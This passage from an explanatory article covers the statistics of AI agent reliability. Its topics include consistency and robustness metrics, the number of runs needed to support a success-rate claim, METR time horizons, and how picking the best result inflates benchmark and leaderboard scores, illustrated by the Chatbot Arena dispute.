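- *Consistency* is whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar amounts of time and money.
- *Robustness* is how much of an agent's accuracy survives a change in wording, tools or data.
- *Predictability* is whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, and whether it is more confident when it is right.
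- *Safety* is how often an agent breaks a rule, such as checking a customer's identity, and how serious the consequences are.

To measure consistency of outcome, the researchers ran each task five times and calculated (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. The agent's score is the average over tasks.

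An earlier version of this metric used the wrong formula for the variance of the runs, which inflated it by a quarter when there were five runs. The metric was meant to compare that variance with the largest possible at the same success rate, so every task with mixed results came out below zero, and the software rounded it up to zero. An agent that succeeded in four runs out of five therefore scored the same as one that succeeded in two. The range of 30% to 75% that Rabanser and colleagues first announced comes from this version. With the corrected formula, the 15 agents on the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* range from 0.55 to 0.87.

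Princeton University's *GPT-5.5*, a page of results for that model, gives it 79.5% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.829 on the airline tasks. With five runs per task, this means two runs of the same task ended differently about 11% of the time. For comparison, the figure would be 32% for the imaginary agent with random failures and zero for the one with fixed failures. GPT-5.5's failures are therefore closer to fixed than random, at least on these 26 tasks.

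An agent that fails a task every time also counts as consistent. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds 16.7% of the time, but its outcome consistency of 0.80 is the fifth highest of the 15. The researchers found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest this is because larger models have more ways to approach a problem. Small models may also score well partly because they fail the same tasks every time.

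The researchers tested robustness by comparing accuracy before and after three kinds of change. In the first, another model rewrote each instruction in five ways, imitating real users' typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In the second, software around the agent's tools introduced faults such as timeouts and refused connections into 20% of calls. The third changed the format of the data but not its content, so that a departure time of 14:00:00 might become 2:00 PM and a field called `flight_number` might become `flightNumber`.

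Most agents kept nearly all their accuracy when tools failed or formats changed, but some lost much more when tasks were reworded. On the tracker, the scores for rewording range from 0.76 to 0.96. A score of 0.80 means an agent that solved 80% of the original tasks would solve 64% of the reworded ones. The losses were larger on GAIA than on the airline tasks, perhaps because an airline agent has only a few valid actions, while an agent that misreads a GAIA question can start a completely different web search.

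The good results on faults deserve some caution because the test was mild. In the paper's pseudocode, the software that introduces a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail about one time in ten, so the agent has to handle an error in only about 2% of its calls. An hour-long payment system outage would be much harder for a refund agent to handle. Rabanser and colleagues say that their changes to data and tools cover only part of what happens in real use and leave out, for example, changes to a database's structure.

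The rewording test has the opposite weakness, since some of the losses may not be the agent's fault. A rewritten instruction can change the task slightly. In one of the paper's examples, a customer who "would like to depart after 11 AM" becomes one who wants nothing before 11. That example comes from a stronger kind of rewording than the main tests used. Ordinary variation between runs can also lower the score, because the researchers count any improvement after rewording as no change. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) proposes statistical methods for measuring consistency under changes that preserve meaning.

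A ratio of overall accuracies can hide changes as well. If rewording makes the refund agent fail five requests it used to get right and get right five it used to fail, its robustness score is 1, even though ten customers would get a different result because of how they phrased the request. Evaluators can detect this by comparing results for each request, with enough repeated runs to separate the effect of wording from chance.

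### Whether reliability has kept up with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues mainly conclude that reliability rose much more slowly than accuracy over the two years of models they tested. Overall reliability, the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. They keep safety out of the average so that good results elsewhere can't hide rare but serious harm.

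The conclusion depends partly on how they built the average. The Princeton page for GPT-5.5 and its counterpart, Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku*, show where the improvement on the airline tasks came from:

| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 79.5% |
| Consistency | 0.743 | 0.839 |
| Robustness | 0.979 | 0.973 |
| Predictability | 0.380 | 0.844 |
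| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.89 |

Robustness could barely rise because it was almost at its maximum in 2024. More than four fifths of the gain in overall reliability came from predictability, which depends heavily on accuracy. The predictability score is 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result, with a success counted as 1 and a failure as 0. An agent that always claims 90% confidence would score 0.35 if it were right 20% of the time and 0.83 if it were right 80% of the time, though it would be no better at telling its successes from its failures. GPT-5.5 does seem to be better at this, since it was more confident about the success in 72% of comparisons between a success and a failure, compared with 41% for Claude 3 Haiku.

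The separate measures are better evidence than the average. Consistency on the airline tasks rose by about 0.10 while accuracy nearly quadrupled, which supports the researchers' view that more capable models don't automatically become much more consistent.

They also argue that high capability ensures reliability only when accuracy is near perfect, so reliability otherwise needs its own measurement. The formula for outcome consistency supports this. At 80% accuracy, the score can be as low as 0.36, but it must be at least 0.81 at 95% accuracy and at least 0.96 at 99%. If the refund agent really met its makers' 99% target, its outcomes could vary little between runs, but the accuracy figure would apply only to the wording and conditions tested and wouldn't show how serious the remaining errors were. In the airline tasks, the newest models broke rules much less often than older ones, but the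 most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

### Longer tasks

A simple calculation suggests that reliability should fall as tasks get longer. If an agent has to complete every step correctly, and each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, it will complete 82% of 20-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks. To complete 99% of 20-step tasks, it would need to get each step right about 99.95% of the time.

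Real agents don't follow this calculation closely. They sometimes correct their mistakes, which makes long tasks easier than the formula implies, and sometimes an early mistake spoils everything after it. Bjarnason and colleagues expect variation to grow with task length, because an early difference can affect more later steps, but they did not compare short and long tasks. Their harnesses also kept the full history of each run, so they did not test how variation changes when an agent summarises its history to save space, as many commercial agents do.

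GAIA offers a more direct comparison because its questions come in three levels of difficulty, from one or two steps to six or more. Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy fell with each level for every model. Costs became less predictable for most models, and the Gemini models and many of the Claude models took far more actions on harder questions. Outcomes became less consistent with difficulty for some models and more consistent for others, probably because the latter failed the hardest questions every time. Robustness to faults and format changes stayed about the same.

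The harder GAIA questions also need more tools and more complicated reasoning, so these results can't isolate the effect of length. The tasks were also short, with a limit of ten minutes for a GAIA question and five for an airline request. If the makers test their agent on refunds that take three steps, they should be cautious about assuming the same success rate for a dispute that takes thirty.

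## How many tasks and runs a claim needs

The refund agent's makers want to claim a success rate of 99%. The amount of testing they need depends on whether the claim covers one particular request or all the refund requests customers make. The calculation is simpler for one request.

### One task and no failures

Suppose the makers run the agent n times on a single request and every run succeeds. If its success probability on that request is R, the chance of such a streak is R^n. Once the streak is long enough for R^n to fall to 5%, an agent with a success probability of R or lower has at most one chance in twenty of producing it. The makers can then say with 95% confidence that the true probability is at least R. Setting R^n equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives the length of streak they need:

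n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(R)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the makers round the result up to a whole number.

| Success probability to show | Runs needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.999% | 299,572 |

The last row is the top of the range that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan proposed for high-stakes autonomous work.

A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answers. After n runs without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. The rule works because ln(0.05) is very close to −3 and, for a small failure rate f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f. A hundred runs without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is below about 3%, which isn't enough to claim 99% reliability.

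The 95% means that agents below the mark seldom pass the test, not that this agent has a 95% chance of being above it. Good agents often fail the test too. An agent with a 99.5% success probability fails half as often as the claim allows, but it would complete 299 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. Even an agent at 99.9% would fail the test about one time in four.

The makers can give good agents a fairer test by allowing one failure. They then need 473 runs to show 99% reliability, because that is how many it takes for an agent at 99% to have only a 5% chance of failing at most once. This is 58% more runs than a test that allows no failures, but an agent at 99.9% now passes 92% of the time. The makers have to choose the number of allowed failures before they start, because extending the test whenever a failure turns up gives a weak agent extra chances to pass.

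### When some of the runs fail

If the agent succeeds in 18 of 20 runs, the exact 95% binomial interval for its success rate is about 68% to 99%. The lower end is the rate at which 18 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which 18 or fewer would. So an agent that succeeds in 90% of 20 runs might still have a true failure rate of almost one in three.

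Many people use a simpler formula, the normal approximation, which is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the observed success rate and n is the number of trials. For 80 successes in 100 trials, it gives 72% to 88%, close to the exact interval of 71% to 87%. For 18 in 20, it gives 77% to 103%, even though a success rate can't exceed 100%.

The approximation assumes that chance spreads scores evenly on both sides of the true rate, but near 100% there is much more room below than above. It also estimates the spread from the observed score, so a perfect score gives a spread of zero. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, an estimated error of zero doesn't establish that the agent always succeeds. An agent with a true success probability of 99% will get a perfect score over 100 runs 37% of the time, and each time the approximation gives an interval containing only 100%, which excludes the true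 rate. The exact interval for 100 out of 100 is 96% to 100%.

### Many tasks

Customers' refund requests vary, so a claim about handling them needs many tasks. The streak formula still works for a claim about the average success rate, provided that the makers draw requests at random from the population and run each one once. If the agent handles 299 different requests drawn this way without a failure, the makers can claim with 95% confidence that its average success rate is at least 99%. This holds whether the agent's rare failures always occur on the same requests or occur at random.

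A consistency claim needs many more runs. The makers claimed that the agent has a success probability of at least 99% on each of at least 95% of requests. To show this with streaks of successes alone, they would have to draw 62 requests and run each one 299 times without a failure. They need 62 requests rather than 59 because a request whose success probability is below 99% still has up to a one in twenty chance of passing all 299 runs. The total is about 18,500 runs, and a single failure would leave the claim unproven. Even an agent with a success probability of 99.99% on every request would pass this test only about 16% of the time.

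Most evaluators report an average instead, and need to know how precise it is. Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of an average score over M tasks with N runs each:

variance = (τ² + E[ρ(1 − ρ)] ÷ N) ÷ M

Here ρ is the agent's success probability on a task, and τ² is the variance of ρ across the task population, so τ² measures how much the tasks vary in difficulty for the agent. E[ρ(1 − ρ)] is the average variance between runs of the same task. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score.

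Suppose the refund agent's true average is 80% and τ² is 0.08. This puts it halfway between the two imaginary agents, since τ² is 0 when every request has the same success probability and 0.16 when the agent always fails the same fifth of them. E[ρ(1 − ρ)] is then 0.8 − 0.8² − 0.08, which is also 0.08. With 100 requests, the standard errors are:

| Agent averaging 80% | One run per request | Ten runs per request | Unlimited runs |
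|---|---|---|---|
| Random failures (τ² = 0) | 4.0 points | 1.3 points | 0 |
| Halfway between (τ² = 0.08) | 4.0 points | 3.0 points | 2.8 points |
| Fixed failures (τ² = 0.16) | 4.0 points | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |

For the agent in the middle row, ten times as many runs reduce the standard error by only a quarter, and no number of reruns will bring it below 2.8 points. The remaining error comes from having drawn these 100 requests and not others. If the makers used the same 1,000 runs on 1,000 different requests, the standard error would be 1.3 points. Reruns can't replace more tasks, but they are the only way to find out which requests the agent handles inconsistently. They also usually take less work than adding requests, because someone has to write each new request and determine the right outcome.

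Evaluators who treat repeated runs of the same task as separate tasks can make a score look far more precise than it is. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and calculated the standard error in two ways. It was 2.5 points when they treated the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks, and 7.3 points, almost three times as much, when they grouped the runs by task.

The τ² term disappears if the makers only want to describe performance on these 100 requests, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy. The standard error for the middle agent is then 2.8 points with one run per request and 0.9 with ten. NIST warns that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, which is their accuracy across similar questions.

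The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. Suppose the makers wrote their 100 requests from 20 templates, changing only the names and amounts, and all five versions of a template are equally hard for the agent. In effect they have 20 tasks with five runs each, and the standard error with one run per request rises from 4.0 to 6.9 points.

An unrepresentative sample does more damage, because the error doesn't shrink as the test grows. The agent might correctly handle 85% of simple refunds and 60% of disputed ones, with disputes making up 20% of real requests but only 5% of the test. Its real success rate would then be 80%, but it would average about 84% on the test. With 100 requests, the interval would usually be wide enough to include 80%. With 10,000, it would run from about 83% to 84.5%, and the makers would be confident in a rate that is too high.

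### Comparing two versions

The makers often want to know whether a new version of the agent is better than the old one. Suppose the new version succeeds on 85 of the 100 requests and the old one on 80. Treating the two scores as separate samples gives a standard error of 5.4 points for the difference between them, so a gain of five points could easily be chance.

Both versions faced the same requests, however, and a paired test uses this by looking only at the requests where their results differed. If the versions were equally good, each of these requests would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. Suppose the new version fixes five requests and breaks none. Five tosses of a fair coin all land the same way about 6% of the time, so this is fairly good evidence of an improvement. If the new version instead fixes 15 and breaks 10, the score still rises by five, but 25 tosses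 of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven 42% of the time.

Comparing a model's results on each task before and after a change, known as pairing, can give much clearer evidence than comparing averages. Milletarì and Kundu ran the model Qwen-3.8-27b repeatedly on 104 simulated booking tasks, before and after further training. Its average success rate rose from 53.4% to 62.7%, but the 95% intervals around the two averages overlap. The paired results are much clearer, with 62 tasks improving and only 24 getting worse. If improving and getting worse were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tries.

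Before running a comparison, evaluators can calculate its power, which is the chance that it will detect a difference of a given size if the difference exists. They commonly aim for 80%. Suppose the new refund agent really fixes 10% of requests and breaks 5%. A paired test on 100 requests would detect the improvement about a quarter of the time at best. Reaching 80% takes about 470 requests, or about 900 for each version if the two get different requests.

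Bjarnason and colleagues made a similar calculation for repeated passes through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They assumed that scores vary between passes with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, the median in their experiment. Two passes by each agent are then enough to detect a difference of 5 points with 80% power. The number of passes needed quadruples when the difference halves, so detecting 2 points takes about 9 passes and detecting 1 point takes 36, or 18,000 runs per agent. Repeated passes can establish that one agent is better on these 500 tasks, but showing that its lead extends further requires testing on other tasks.

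### Separating hard questions from unlucky runs

The variance formula needs only averages. Evaluators with more data can fit a statistical model of how each success came about. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) does this with generalised linear mixed models, which are standard in other fields but which AI evaluators seldom use. In the simplest version, the odds of a correct answer depend on the language model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and the difficulties are random draws from a bell-shaped distribution.

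Keller and colleagues fitted mixed models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. The mixed models gave estimates of generalised accuracy close to those from simple averages but with narrower confidence intervals, so an evaluator can get more precision from the same runs.

The method also shows where the variation comes from. The tested models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one about reading small tables and the other about spotting invalid arguments. Difficulty varied more from question to question in the table set, while repeated answers to the same question varied more in the argument set. These patterns are milder versions of fixed and random failures, respectively, and the 83% average doesn't distinguish between them.

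The extra precision depends on extra assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, which evaluators can only partly check. The refund agent's makers couldn't use the method on their single pass because, with one agent and one run per request, they couldn't tell a hard request from an unlucky run.

On GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, NIST found that the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. People may be poor judges of what is hard for a language model. This matters for the best-known measure of AI progress, which rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person.

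### METR's time horizons

METR measures an agent's time horizon. It estimates how long a human expert takes over each task in its suite, runs the agent on the tasks several times, and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports 80% horizons, which are much shorter. In a forum post in *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) quotes METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

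GPT-5's failures near its 50% horizon depended partly on the task and partly on chance. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's curve has two adjustable numbers, the 50% horizon h and a steepness β. Together they give a horizon for any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

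Putting the two figures for GPT-5 into this formula gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR is right not to publish such figures, because hardly any data constrain the fitted curve at that level, and a few odd failures on easy tasks can change its shape. Even the 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement, because the same two numbers determine it.

A METR note of January 2026 estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, close to the 299 in the table above. Much less than 1% of the tasks could be faulty, just as a grader's errors have to be rarer than the failures a claim allows. METR's expanded suite, adopted at the end of that month, had only about 230 tasks across all lengths, from one second to more than 20 hours.

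Even at 50%, the intervals became very wide as models improved. The note gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had only 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Because the model consistently failed so few of the long tasks, the data put little limit on how high its horizon might be. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

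METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling its own results and refitting the curve each time. It draws groups of related tasks first, then tasks within the groups, and then attempts at each task, so the intervals account for the dependence between similar tasks. In a March 2026 analysis, METR concludes that the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. For example, leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to just over 7.

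The intervals don't cover every source of error. In the same analysis, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change could only improve the results, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper without the occasional failure on an easy task. The 80% horizon almost doubled. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

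Human working time is also an uneven scale of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking a person 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. An increase in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore represents much less progress than an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. The human times are also estimates, some based on a handful of attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by 14%, and that accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

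The trend is more reliable than any single horizon because it compares models whose horizons differ by factors of hundreds or thousands. ErnestScribbler's estimates of how fast horizons double changed by less than 10% under every variation. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on the expanded suite in January, most fell within the earlier intervals.

METR revised the suite again on 20 November 2026, in a report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The longer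 tasks should help with the shortage of tasks at the top of the range. The open-ended ones make the sample more like real research, but people have to judge the results, which brings back the problem of graders disagreeing.

METR said in a January note that a 50% horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can delegate shorter tasks to the model. Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes have serious consequences or are hard to spot. Halving the number of failures may not halve the work of dealing with them, because the remaining failures tend to be more complicated. METR's tasks are also mostly self-contained software problems with clear criteria for success. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use.

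*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap is also large in AI companies' own research. At 80% success, Naam's METR-based estimates of the time horizon are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful because the estimates were converted from a general index of AI ability, not measured by METR. The direction of the gap agrees with METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks.

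### Driverless cars

The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars, where failures are much rarer. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, starts from the death rate on American roads, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. If each mile counts as a run, the rule of three gives 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that it is no deadlier than human drivers, a driverless fleet would have to cover that distance without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years.

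Estimating the death rate itself to within 20% takes even more driving. Researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had reported 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025. Even if there had been no deaths over that distance, the rule of three would only have put the death rate below about 2.4 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human average. Serious injuries are more common, so it takes fewer miles to draw conclusions about them. Waymo reported 91% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same cities.

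This is strong evidence about injuries but only indirect evidence about deaths, because the crashes that kill people may differ from those that injure them. The company also updated its software and expanded into new areas over those years, so the 127 million miles combine many configurations and a changing task population. Applying the total to the current software requires assuming that the updates made it no worse.

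## How picking the best result inflates a score

A confidence interval accounts for luck in a score only if nobody chose the score because it was high. Suppose the refund agent's makers wrote ten versions of its prompt, tested each on 100 requests and announced the best result. Even if all ten versions are equally good, some will score higher by luck, and the makers will have picked the luckiest. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the bidder who most overestimates the value of an oil field tends to win it and pay too much.

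### The size of the effect

Suppose each version has a true success rate of 80%, and luck affects each score independently. The result of a single run has a standard deviation σ of √(0.8 × 0.2), or 0.4, so a score based on n = 100 requests has a standard error of σ ÷ √n, or 4 points. Such scores roughly follow a bell curve, on which the chance of beating the truth by more than t standard errors falls roughly as e^(−t²/2). Among k versions, about k × e^(−t²/2) will do so. The best score should lie near the point where this number is one, which is at t = √(2 ln k). It therefore exceeds the truth by roughly:

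σ × √(2 ln k) ÷ √n

This formula is easy to remember but gives too high a figure, especially for small k, because very high scores are somewhat rarer than e^(−t²/2) implies. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, point out that for four versions it gives 1.67 standard errors when the correct average is 1.03. The table compares the formula with the exact averages for a bell curve:

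| Equally good versions tried | √(2 ln k) | Exact average, in standard errors | Average best score, 100 requests | Average best score, 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18 | 0.56 | 82.3% | 80.7% |
| 5 | 1.79 | 1.16 | 84.7% | 81.5% |
| 10 | 2.15 | 1.54 | 86.2% | 81.9% |
| 20 | 2.45 | 1.87 | 87.5% | 82.4% |
| 50 | 2.80 | 2.25 | 89.0% | 82.8% |

If every version has a true success rate of 80% and is tested on 100 requests, the best of ten versions scores about 86% on average, and the best of 50 about 89%. The usual 95% interval for 89 successes in 100 runs from about 81% to 94%, which excludes the true rate of 80%. Most of the inflation comes from the first few versions, since going from 10 to 50 adds less than three points. Testing each version on ten times as many requests cuts the inflation by about two thirds.

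Noise doesn't always follow a bell curve. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) proves an upper limit on the average inflation for noise of any shape. If the scores are independent, the limit is √((k − 1) ÷ 2k) × √V, where k is the number of versions and V is the sum of their scores' variances. For ten versions with standard errors of 4 points, the limit is 8.5 points, compared with an average inflation of 6.2 points for a bell curve. For 50 versions, the limit is almost 20 points, compared with 9, so it is less informative for large searches.

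### Shared tasks and real differences

The makers would normally test all ten versions on the same 100 requests, which reduces the winner's curse because only luck that differs between versions contributes to it. If the requests happen to be easy, every version's score rises, and no version gains an advantage over the others.

For the agent halfway between fixed and random failures, half of the variance in a score comes from the choice of requests and half from variation between runs. If all ten versions find the same requests equally hard, only the variation between runs makes their scores differ. The relevant standard error then falls from 4 points to 2.8, and the best of ten averages 84.4% instead of 86.2%. If every version always fails the same 20 requests, they all get the same score and picking the best adds nothing. All the scores can still be too high because the requests happened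 to be easy, but the ordinary confidence interval allows for that.

Viakhirev and colleagues tested eight combinations of prompt and sampling settings for one small language model on questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. When they scored all eight on the same 64 questions, the best score exceeded the best true accuracy by 3.1 points on average. When they split the questions so that each combination got its own eight, the excess was 18.9 points. Using fewer questions per combination made each score noisier, and using different questions meant that some combinations could get easier ones than others.

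Real differences between versions reduce the inflation. Suppose the ten versions' true rates vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 4 points, the same as that of the independent noise. The best score then averages 88.7%. Half of the variance in the scores is real, so on average half of the winner's lead is too. Its true rate is therefore about 84%, and its score is a little over 4 points too high, compared with 6 when all the versions were equally good. If one version were far better than the others, it would win regardless of the noise, and its score would hardly be inflated.

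Some systems automatically choose between versions again and again using the same questions, which inflates the score more than a single choice would. Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions, keeping a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of questions. They then tested the final instructions on 600 other questions. When they used 16 questions to choose, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on the other 600. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a program that searches for better prompts, on a set of school mathematics problems, with 16 questions for choosing. By GEPA's own scores, its prompts improved on the original by an average of 6.2 points, but they were really 0.9 points worse.

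### What developers can select

Developers can inflate a score by running a single configuration several times and reporting only the best run. For example, Bjarnason and colleagues did ten runs with Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, and reporting only the best one would have added 2.5 points to its score.

A "best of five" score can also be calculated in two ways. If the imaginary agent with random failures makes five passes through the 100 requests and its makers report the best pass, the score averages about 85%. If they pick the best of the five runs separately for each request, the score, known as pass@5, is over 99.9%. When the agent itself makes five attempts and chooses one without access to the correct answer, evaluators can fairly count the attempts and the choice together as one run, because the choice is part of the configuration.

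Developers training a model can choose between random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. Viakhirev and colleagues trained 16 copies of a program that recognises handwritten digits, changing only the seed. The copies' true accuracies differed by up to 2.4 points, so some seeds really were better. But when the researchers compared eight of the copies on 64 images, the best score was still 0.8 points above the true accuracy of the best copy.

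Companies also choose which benchmarks to report. Suppose a company compares its new agent with an equally good rival on 20 unrelated benchmarks, using a statistical test that wrongly finds the new agent better 5% of the time. The chance of at least one false win is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If the company announces only one winning benchmark, readers can't tell that it tried 19 others.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

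The best-known dispute about this kind of selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model. A model that scores 50 points higher than another should win about 57% of their comparisons.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) reported that some companies had tested many unreleased models on the site under false names and could then publish only the best result. Between January and March 2025, the researchers identified ten private models from Google and 27 from Meta, which Meta tested shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

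In early April, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on the leaderboard, which puzzled users because the version they could use did not seem that good. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the version on the leaderboard may have differed from theirs because Meta had "optimized" it "for conversationality". The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025), and then added the public version. Even a perfectly measured score, free of the winner's curse, would have described a version that users didn't have. Outsiders also can't calculate how much Meta gained by selection, because the scores of the 27 private models were never public.

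Singh and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how much picking the best variant could raise a score. They generated variants with an average score of 1200 and found that the best of 20 scored about 50 points higher. The paper's summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, which doesn't match. They also entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models on the real site. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

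LMArena's operators disagreed in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They objected that the researchers had arbitrarily chosen the spread of scores that determined the gain in the simulation. By their analysis, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes raises the best score by only about 11 points, and the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. They also said the scores of the identical copies were within the margin of error, and that any company could test private models under a policy they had published in March 2024.

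LMArena's 11 points are a plausible estimate of the effect of luck alone. A score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, so the table above implies that the best of 50 equal variants would score about 14 points too high. The 50 points in the simulation seem to include real differences between variants too, and finding a better model is a legitimate reason to test several. But the margin of error doesn't settle the dispute about the identical copies, because a company that can publish the higher of two scores benefits from chance differences, and 17 points were enough to pass four competitors.

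On 27 May 2025, LMArena changed its policy on companies that had tested more than ten models in parallel before release. It would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until that model had collected 2,000 new votes. The site, now called Arena, later extended this rule. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, classes any score based on pre-release votes as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. It also requires a company that makes its model available on Arena before the general release to confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. A later version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules.

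Both policies still let companies test several private variants and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every result and limit the number of private variants, such as to three at a time. New votes reduce the part of a score that came from luck, but how fast depends on how the site treats the old votes. If it pooled 3,000 votes cast before the company chose its best variant with 2,000 cast afterwards, about three fifths of the inflation would remain.

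### Correcting a leaderboard

A leaderboard can inflate its top score even if every company submits only one system, because ranking the systems selects the luckiest. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this inflation for 14 benchmarks. They used a bootstrap, a method that imitates drawing new test tasks by repeatedly drawing from the existing ones. For SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 systems and 500 tasks in their data, it works as follows:

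1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats. Each task brings the results of all 173 systems with it, so a hard task stays hard for the systems that failed it.
2. Rank the systems on the drawn tasks and find the new leader.
3. Subtract the new leader's score on all 500 tasks from its score on the drawn ones. The difference shows how much this draw flattered it.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
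5. Multiply the average by √(268 ÷ 500), or 0.73, because scores on 268 tasks are noisier than scores on 500.

When systems are nearly tied, the small gaps between their scores are mostly luck, but an ordinary bootstrap would treat those gaps as real. Drawing fewer than 500 tasks makes each draw noisy enough to change the systems' order.

The correction for the top position was 0.9 points, which lowers the scores of the two systems tied for first from 79.2% to 78.3%. The simple formula would give a correction of about 3 points for 13 equally good systems with independent scores near 79% on 500 tasks. The actual correction is smaller because the systems were tested on the same tasks and differ in ability.

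The order at the top was still very uncertain. The top three systems came first in 30.5%, 29.0% and 26.4% of the draws. Xu and colleagues grouped systems whose plausible ranks overlapped, using intervals that covered 80% of the draws, and 13 of the 173 systems fell into the leading group. With intervals covering 99%, the group would have had 29 members.

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, but 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points, the inflation in the top score on the early 2026 leaderboard. Those 7 increases are therefore weak evidence of progress. They may still reflect real improvement, since luck had probably inflated the previous records too. The inflation may also have been different earlier, when fewer systems were competing.

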